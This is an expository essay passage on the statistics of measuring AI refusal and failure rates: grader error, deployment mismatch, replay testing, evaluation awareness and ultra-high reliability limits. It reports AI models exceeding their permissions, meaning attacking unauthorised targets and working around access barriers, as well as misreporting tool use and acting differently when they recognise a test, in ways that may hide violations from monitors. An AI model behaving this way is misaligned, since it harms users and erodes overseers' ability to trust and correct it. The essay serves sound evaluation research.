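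Small changes in specificity also affect the corrected failure rate. Suppose the developer measured a specificity of 99.5 percent on the old model, but the grader's specificity is 99 percent on the new one, perhaps because the new model gives longer explanations when it refuses. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the grader will flag 1.79 percent of responses, and the corrected failure rate will be 1.6 percent.

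Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as J = s + c − 1, the denominator of the correction. When the grader's calibration comes from a different model, the resulting errors grow in proportion to 1/J. In a test on biology questions, the same grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When models shared a calibration, one comparison gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. Fiedler recommends measuring J and its margin of error separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

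### Partial compliance

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires classifying each response as either a failure or not. Many responses are harder to classify. A model may warn the user and then give half of the instructions, or discuss the subject without saying anything an attacker could use.

Researchers use "partial compliance" for some responses they count as refusals and for others they count as harmful. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, it means general information that nobody could act on, and counts as a form of refusal. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it means relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions, and counts as harmful. The grading prompt in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) classes any substantive attempt to fulfil the request as compliance,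 even if partial, and generic text as safe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its grader written rules for borderline cases. Under these rules, a disclaimer followed by the requested details counts as compliance, and so does a fictional story that contains them.

If a model gives full harmful help in 4 of 1,000 responses and partial help in another 9, its refusal rate is 99.6 percent when only full help counts as failure and 98.7 percent when partial help counts too. Kaur notes that a grader that flags borderline responses finds a higher failure rate in the same model. A developer should therefore choose the definition of failure before seeing the results.

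Graders also disagree more about partial help than about full help. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in outside material, and had two graders score the same 14,560 runs. The graders found similar numbers of full successes for the attacker, 819 and 772, but one found 298 cases of partial compliance and the other found 1,060. If partial compliance is counted as success, the attacks worked in about 8 percent of runs according to one grader and 13 percent according to the other.

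*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives every response that is not a clear refusal two separate scores, one for endorsing the harmful aim and one for providing material help. A response that condemns an attack but explains how to carry it out scores low on endorsement and high on help. To turn these scores into a refusal rate, a developer still has to decide how much help counts as a failure.

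## From test prompts to deployed use

Even if every trial is independent and every verdict is correct, 299 trials without a failure are evidence only about the population of requests that the test prompts came from. Users send a different mix. Kaur shows that a clean run puts no upper limit on the failure rate over the deployment distribution (the mix of requests and conditions in real use) unless some assumption links that distribution to the test.

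Suppose a model fails on every harmful request written in verse and on no others. If one test prompt in 10,000 is in verse, a test of 299 prompts will find no failures 97 percent of the time. But if 90 percent of users' harmful requests are in verse, the model will fail on that 90 percent.

One possible link is a limit on how much the two mixes differ. Suppose that no kind of request is more than r times as common in real use as in the test, and that the model treats the same request the same way in both. Then:

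θ in real use ≤ r × θ in the test

This holds because each kind of prompt's contribution to the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of r. If r is 5, a clean run of 299 trials supports only a failure rate of at most 5 percent in real use. Supporting a rate of at most 1 percent would take a test bound of 0.2 percent, which requires 1,497 clean trials. The trials don't measure r, so the developer has to find out what users send.

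### Finding faults and estimating rates

Zhao separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can fix their causes, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a stated limit on its failures. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and acceptance testing to a driving exam, where the examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of mistakes a learner makes in a parallel parking lesson is a poor estimate of the number they would make on a normal trip.

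The number of faults in a system is also a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent about 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

The same applies to jailbreaks. Suppose testers find 50 jailbreaks for one model, each appearing in one of every million real requests, and five for another, each appearing in one of every thousand. The second model fails 100 times as often in use, even though testers found fewer jailbreaks for it.

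Most published safety tests are closer to debug testing. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies its warning about the main safety benchmarks to several other test sets. The fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. The factual accuracy test uses conversations in which users had reported errors, and the tests for users under 18 use some of the most challenging examples from production.

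The failure rate on a hard test is often a safe upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, but prompts that were hard for an old model may be easy for a new one, and the test may leave out the prompts the new model handles badly. Choosing prompts because an old model failed on them also distorts comparisons. Suppose two models each fail on 1 percent of requests, but never on the same ones. If the developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model will refuse none of the prompts and the new one will refuse them all. OpenAI accordingly says it expects lower refusal rates for the older models on its fixed set of jailbreaks.

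### Reweighting by type of request

A developer can use one test for both purposes by including more of the difficult requests and then correcting for their frequency. Zhao describes this as importance sampling. If wᵢ is the share of real harmful requests that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the failure rate on that type, the failure rate in use is:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 blunt requests and 1,000 framed as fiction, and finds the failure rates from the earlier example, 0.2 and 8 percent. The failure rate across the whole test is 4.1 percent. If 90 percent of requests in deployed use are blunt and the rest are framed as fiction, reweighting the results to match lowers the estimate to 0.98 percent.

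The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for a random sample of 2,000 real harmful requests. A random sample would need about 4,100 trials to be as precise, because it would include few of the fictional requests that cause most of the failures. The developer also gets 80 examples of failures on fictional requests, compared with about 16 from the random sample of 2,000.

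Reweighting can't help with a type of request that the developer never tested. If 2 percent of real harmful requests come as photographs of handwritten notes, and the test contained only typed text, the failure rate on the photographs could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Failures on photographs alone could raise the overall failure rate to 2 percent, so no number of typed prompts can support "at least 99 percent". The developer has to test some photographs or exclude them from the claim.

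Types with only a few trials cause a milder version of this problem. If the model never fails, and type i had nᵢ trials, the 95 percent bound on the failure rate in use is roughly

3 × the largest value of wᵢ / nᵢ

The bound therefore depends on the type of request with the fewest trials relative to its share of real use. Suppose a model refused all 300 test prompts, of which 30 were fictional, but fiction makes up half of real harmful requests. The bound on the failure rate is then 3 × 0.5 / 30, or 5 percent. Splitting the 300 trials evenly between fictional and other prompts would have reduced it to 1 percent.

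The shares can be hard to estimate. Zhao notes that deployment records may contain few examples of important kinds of task, and that privacy limits what developers can use. The choice of shares can change the result considerably. In an evaluation of the HIP-LLM method, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose questions are 80 percent of the first kind should expect about 84 percent correct answers, compared with about 62 percent for a user with the opposite mix.

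Requests of the same type can also differ in ways that affect the result. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A developer who tests fictional requests in tidy, grammatical English has not measured the failure rate on the misspelled versions that users may type. The test needs to include such variations about as often as users produce them.

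### Whose failure rate?

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in nine languages but fails on 10 percent of those in a tenth language. If harmful requests are split evenly among the ten languages, its overall refusal rate is 99 percent. That figure is correct for the mix but misleading for speakers of the tenth language. If only 1 percent of harmful requests were in that language, the overall refusal rate would be 99.9 percent, and the model would still fail on 10 percent of the harmful requests in that language.

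Any request belongs to many classes at once, such as harmful requests, harmful requests in the tenth language, and harmful requests in that language about explosives. Each is a possible reference class, a group whose failure rate someone might apply to the request.

Hempel discussed the same difficulty in his 1968 paper on probabilistic explanation. Jones has been infected with the malaria parasite, and 90 percent of infected people fall ill. But Jones also has one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95 percent of people with one copy don't fall ill. Jones belongs to both groups, yet one statistic would explain why he fell ill and the other why he stayed well. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity rules out the first explanation. Roughly, a probability for a broad class can't explain a case if we know the case belongs to a narrower class with a different probability. Among infected people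 who have the gene, 95 percent stay well, so the 90 percent figure no longer applies to Jones.

By the same rule, a developer who knows the results for each language can't use the 99 percent refusal rate for harmful requests to explain a refusal in the tenth language, because the relevant rate there is 90 percent.

Hempel limited the requirement to explanations of events that have already happened. How strongly to expect the next request to be refused is a separate question, which he thought should be answered using all the available evidence. He regarded the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, as one version of this principle. That rule again gives 90 percent for the tenth language.

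Estimates for narrower classes are less reliable because each class contains fewer trials. If a developer runs 300 trials without a failure, split evenly among ten languages, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent for each language. Dividing each language among ten subjects leaves three trials per class and raises the bound to 63 percent.

W. C. Humphreys objected that any case also belongs to some tiny class, such as a particular group of four people, whose rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. He argued that Hempel's requirement would therefore disqualify almost every statistical explanation. Hempel replied that a reference class has to be a repeatable kind of event rather than a list of individuals. In a refusal test, the class could therefore be "harmful requests in the tenth language" but not "prompts 17, 120, 288 and 300".

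He also revised the requirement to cover only classes whose probabilities are known. This makes it practical, but it applies only to the breakdowns developers already have and doesn't oblige them to collect any. A developer who never tested the tenth language has no figure for it, and so can satisfy the requirement while quoting an overall rate.

Zhao reaches a similar conclusion from software engineering, where two people running the same program can have different failure rates because they use it differently. A refusal rate for users in general may not match the rate for any particular user.

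### How closely benchmarks resemble real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public collection of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by shared words and with a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
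|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. By other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that using both benchmarks does not show a developer what deployment looks like, because both come from a narrow part of the possible range of attacks.

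However, the comparison is only weak evidence about refusal rates. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, and most ordinary queries have nothing to do with weapons or malware. Harmful test prompts would differ from those queries even if they matched real attacks exactly. Kaur acknowledges this, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks, which would be needed to test how closely the benchmarks resemble them. A difference in wording also doesn't show a difference in failure rate, since a model may refuse two very different requests equally reliably.

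### A clean result in one setting

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the setting can matter. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

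Other tests in the same system card support this. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error during office work, it tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

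These tests measure whether an agent stays within its permissions, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. But inferring Astra's general behaviour from the first test would have given the wrong answer for the others, and running the first test more times would not have corrected it.

### Replaying real conversations

A more direct way to link a test to real use is to draw the prompts from it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers randomly sample recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for misbehaviour. If users keep sending the same mix of requests, r is close to 1 and the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate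 after release.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task. Coding agents read files, run programs and contact other services, so another language model simulated the responses to these actions. That model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

A monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4 for severity. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra had 34 flags at severity 3, or 0.063 percent of tasks, and Sol had 73, or 0.135 percent. Neither had any at severity 4. The 95 percent interval for Astra's rate is about 0.04 to 0.09 percent, and the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

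OpenAI notes that its staff use Codex differently from outside customers, so the results do not directly measure safety for those customers. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge shown a real and a simulated version of the same task picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from violations the monitor missed. Missed violations could explain the whole drop only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by Sol.

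The Codex replay measured misbehaviour across all tasks, so it doesn't give a refusal rate. The same method could produce one if the developer picked out the harmful requests, but these may be rare. If one conversation in 1,000 had one, the developer would have to replay about 299,000 conversations to get 299 harmful requests.

### Checking forecasts against later use

Williams and colleagues compared forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use, with the real rates after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

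For the categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Tests built from difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Yet for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially, but its average score was no better. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when some categories are always far more common than others.

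The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a forecast of refusal failures were too low by the same factor, a forecast rate of 0.05 percent would mean a real rate of about 1 percent.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that changes in what users ask could not cause errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers consider many of these problems fixable, but warn that the method may still miss sudden changes in what a model can do. Old conversations can't include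 requests that users will send only once a new model can handle them.

Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations, as OpenAI points out, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but weak support for a claim about a 1 percent limit.

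### When the model recognises a test

Even when test prompts match real requests, a test can understate the failure rate in use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request that it takes for a test and fails to refuse 5 percent of the rest. If it recognises 99 percent of test prompts and mistakes 5 percent of real requests for tests, its failure rate is 0.05 percent in the test and 4.75 percent in use.

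More trials may add almost no evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a bad model has a 50 percent chance of detecting the test early on, and refuses everything once it does. It will pass a test of any length at least half the time. Even if a good model always passes, a clean run can at most double the odds that the model is good. Kaur makes the general point that when a single decision by the model governs all its answers, that decision limits how much evidence the answers can provide together.

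One way to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to ask a model whether a transcript came from a test. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while it answers.

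Another method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. Rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all the measures used, which is one of the main arguments for replaying real traffic.

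Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does. The remaining tasks may therefore still include some that Astra recognised as tests.

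Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found explicit awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded they weren't real, the 60 attacks in 499 runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. The institute does not yet know how much this affected the results. To correct a failure rate for evaluation awareness, a developer would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how that changes its behaviour.

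### Attackers who choose their requests

Reweighting treats the mix of requests as fixed, but attackers change what they send when they learn what works. If they discover that the model fails 10 percent of the time in the tenth language, they will switch to it. The failure rate on their requests will then rise from 1 to 10 percent, even though the model is the same. For such attackers, the failure rate on the type of request the model handles worst is more informative than the average, and that type may be one the developer never thought of. Kaur lists past-tense wording, encoded text and role-play among the variants that have worked against models trained to refuse the usual versions, and recommends reporting results on kinds of attack that were held back from development.

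A fixed list of prompts can't show how a model handles an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra against automated attackers that converse with the model and adjust their approach based on its answers. These attackers were quite different from those used in Astra's training. Astra did better than earlier models, which is some evidence that its training also works against new kinds of attacks. However, the automated attackers may not use the strategies that people will try after release.

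Adaptive attacks also change what counts as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial requires a different attacker to start again with nothing carried over from the first. Counting the messages separately would make the evidence look up to 100 times larger than it is.

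One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. In an example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 refusals if the unsafe model failed to refuse one request in 1,000 and the safe model one in 2,000.

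A failed campaign is evidence this strong only if the campaign succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it succeeded against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, five failed campaigns would raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 7.6. Developers can estimate the first rate by running the attack on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be safe.

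### After an update

A link between a test and real use holds only while both stay the same. Zhao lists the parts of a service that can change its failure rate: the model's weights, system prompt, text-generation settings, sources it can search, filters, stored responses and the rules for choosing which model answers. Users' requests and the grader can also change. A new grader may change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

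A change to the filters can make a claim false even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 4 percent of harmful requests, and filters stop 80 percent of those answers, so users receive harmful help for 0.8 percent of harmful requests. If the company loosens the filters to reduce wrongful refusals and they stop only 70 percent, the rate rises to 1.2 percent, above the 1 percent that a 99 percent claim allows. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product, so those results would not reveal such a change.

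Updates can come quickly. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and added results for GPT-6 Luna to it on 22 September. It published a new set of evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and its *Deployment safety* page lists another Luna update dated 29 October. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A refusal rate measured in early September may therefore describe a model that many users no longer have.

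Rates can also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. They couldn't fully separate the causes because OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during the same period.

Zhao suggests that every reliability claim should name the changes that would require a new assessment, and that light monitoring should continue between full tests. Monitoring draws directly on the deployment distribution. But users choose which problems to report, and someone who wanted help with a crime is unlikely to report that the model gave it.

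## Failures too rare to count directly

A 99 percent refusal rate may be far too low, even if it holds in real use. A model that receives a million harmful requests and refuses 99 percent of them will give harmful help about 10,000 times. At 99.99 percent, it will still do so about 100 times.

How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. Ten thousand explanations of how to pick a lock might do little damage, but one correct recipe for a pathogen could kill many people. For requests of that kind, a developer may want a 95 percent chance of no failures at all. Over a million independent requests, this requires

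(1 − θ)^1,000,000 ≥ 0.95

so θ can be at most about one in 19.5 million. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 58 million trials without a failure.

### Why testing alone falls short

Aviation engineers have long worked with requirements this strict. Civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

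They then ask whether testing could ever show that software meets the requirement. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, their Bayesian formula gives the chance that it runs for another t hours:

P(no failure for another t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b represent what the assessor believed before the test. An assessor with no prior knowledge sets a to 1 and b to 0. A program that has run for some time without failure then has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. This assessor would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

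A strong prior can replace some of the testing, but almost all of the confidence then has to come from the prior. If a is 1, the program has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours. For an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000. The assessor must therefore have been nearly as confident before the test as after it.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

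Fixing each failure as it appears, as developers do when they train a model to refuse known jailbreaks, doesn't solve the problem. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In one set of tests that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six programs until each met the one-in-a-billion requirement. Even if the trend continued that far, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

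Adding a second safeguard helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If a model and a filter each missed 1 percent of harmful requests independently, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs for the same task tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. If half of the requests that the model misses also get past the filter, one in 200 harmful requests would get past both.

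Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives inputs slowly but processes them quickly can go through a lifetime of use in a short test. If it receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Developers can similarly shorten tests of a language model by running many copies at once. If 10,000 copies each answered a prompt every ten seconds, 58 million trials would take about 16 hours.

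The developer's main obstacles are therefore finding 58 million harmful requests that resemble real ones and grading the responses, rather than the time needed to run the model. A grader that mistakes 0.5 percent of refusals for failures would raise about 290,000 false alarms.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars show what happens when a company collects this much evidence after release. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to match or beat American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles:

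| What the miles have to show, with 95 percent confidence | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million |

At that time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is almost exactly the first figure for deaths.

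This does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's published comparison groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes and gives no separate figure for deaths. It implies about three of these crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

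The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for these miles. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas, while the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports a similar point from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

The calculation also assumes that the cars and how people use them stay the same, as Strigini points out, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Zhao and colleagues say the failure rate per mile may vary because of software updates and changing surroundings.

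The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that its benchmark for human drivers predicts. The benchmark adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74 percent.

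Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries probably cause fewer deaths too, but that inference needs its own evidence. Kaur compares the problem to drug trials, where researchers often measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, instead of deaths. That measure is useful only if it predicts deaths in the patients concerned. A developer who counts common, minor failures to refuse and infers the rate of catastrophic ones makes the same kind of inference.

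Waymo had to put its cars on the road before it could collect this evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately before many of them were in use. Waiting for failures after release could be unacceptable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur puts a number on how much a test can show before anyone runs it. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an unsafe failure rate, p₁, and an acceptable one, p₀, given the number of trials the developer can afford. Results in favour of the acceptable rate have one ceiling, and results in favour of the unsafe rate have another. With a fixed set of prompts, the best possible evidence for the acceptable rate is a clean run, which has the likelihood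 ratio

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

For 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is about 0.77, the same small shift of 1.3 to 1 as in Kaur's earlier example. Rescoring or regrouping the same responses cannot raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

The result would be weak even if the lower of the two rates were zero. A model that never fails passes all 520 prompts every time, while a model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent passes them all 59 percent of the time. A clean run therefore can't favour any lower rate over 0.1 percent by more than about 1.7 to 1.

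Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has exactly one failure. In each row below, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate:

| Unsafe rate | After 520 clean trials, the odds favour | After one failure in 520, the odds favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The acceptable rate, by 13.7 to 1 | The acceptable rate, by 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | The acceptable rate, by 3.7 to 1 | The acceptable rate, by 1.8 to 1 |
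| 0.1% | The acceptable rate, by 1.3 to 1 | The unsafe rate, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | The acceptable rate, by 1.03 to 1 | The unsafe rate, by 1.95 to 1 |
| 0.001% | The acceptable rate, by 1.003 to 1 | The unsafe rate, by 1.99 to 1 |

These are likelihood ratios, so they give the odds for someone who started at even odds. At an unsafe rate of 1 percent, 520 trials would produce about five failures on average, so a single failure is good news. When failures are much rarer, either model would almost certainly produce a clean run, so a clean run barely changes the odds. A single failure then counts for more, but it can never favour the unsafe rate by more than 2 to 1, because that rate is only twice the acceptable one.

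The number of clean trials needed to shift the odds rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Shift in favour of the acceptable rate | Unsafe rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a run with no unsafe responses cannot even double the odds once the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should then stop building larger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, since nobody has good measurements.

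A developer can also count a more common event, such as borderline responses, which a test of ordinary size may be able to measure. The developer then has to show that these responses predict severe failures.

### Why attack success rate is not enough

The same formula applies to attack campaigns, where one failure by a skilled attacker can outweigh thousands of refused prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign gets harmful help from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If m independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

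Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ᵐ

At the success rates of 90 and 10 percent in Kaur's earlier example, two failed campaigns favour the acceptable model by 81 to 1, and three favour it by 729 to 1.

Evaluators usually report only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got harmful help. That figure cannot show how much a failed attack is worth, which depends on the difference between q₁ and q₀:

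| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Odds for the acceptable model after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 2 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the attack works on half of unsafe models and almost no acceptable ones than if it works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. If an attack works equally often on both, its failure is not evidence either way.

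All these rates are hypothetical, and the largest ratios depend heavily on the campaigns being independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the attackers share a blind spot that makes every campaign against this model fail. An unsafe model would then survive all five campaigns at least 5 percent of the time, and the odds in the first row would drop from 59,049 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If one team runs all five campaigns with the same methods, the last four may therefore add little to the first. Campaigns by teams with different methods would give stronger evidence.

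### Importance sampling

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. One of the oldest methods is importance sampling. The earlier version tested some types of request more often than users send them and then corrected for their frequency. The same idea works for a model's responses. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, collect its failures, and give each one a weight:

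weight = probability of the response from the original model / probability from the altered model

The sum of the weights, divided by the number of responses sampled, estimates the original model's failure rate. For example, if the original model gives a certain harmful response once in a million responses and the altered model gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as 0.00001 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 responses from the altered model will contain about 100 occurrences, with a total weight of about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of about one in a million.

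The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the original model also fails in ways that the altered model rarely does. Suppose the original model gives a second harmful response nine times in a million, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be one in a million when the true rate is ten in a million. If the second response appears once, its weight of 0.9 will dominate the total, and the estimate will be about 90 times too high.

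For ordinary software, researchers can sometimes use proof to reduce the range of inputs they need to test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that provably works on all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43 percent of those it receives. Testers then need to sample only the other 0.57 percent, where each test is 176 times as informative. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model refuses every request in some broad category, so researchers can't use this method for refusal rates.

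### Amplifying failures and extrapolating back

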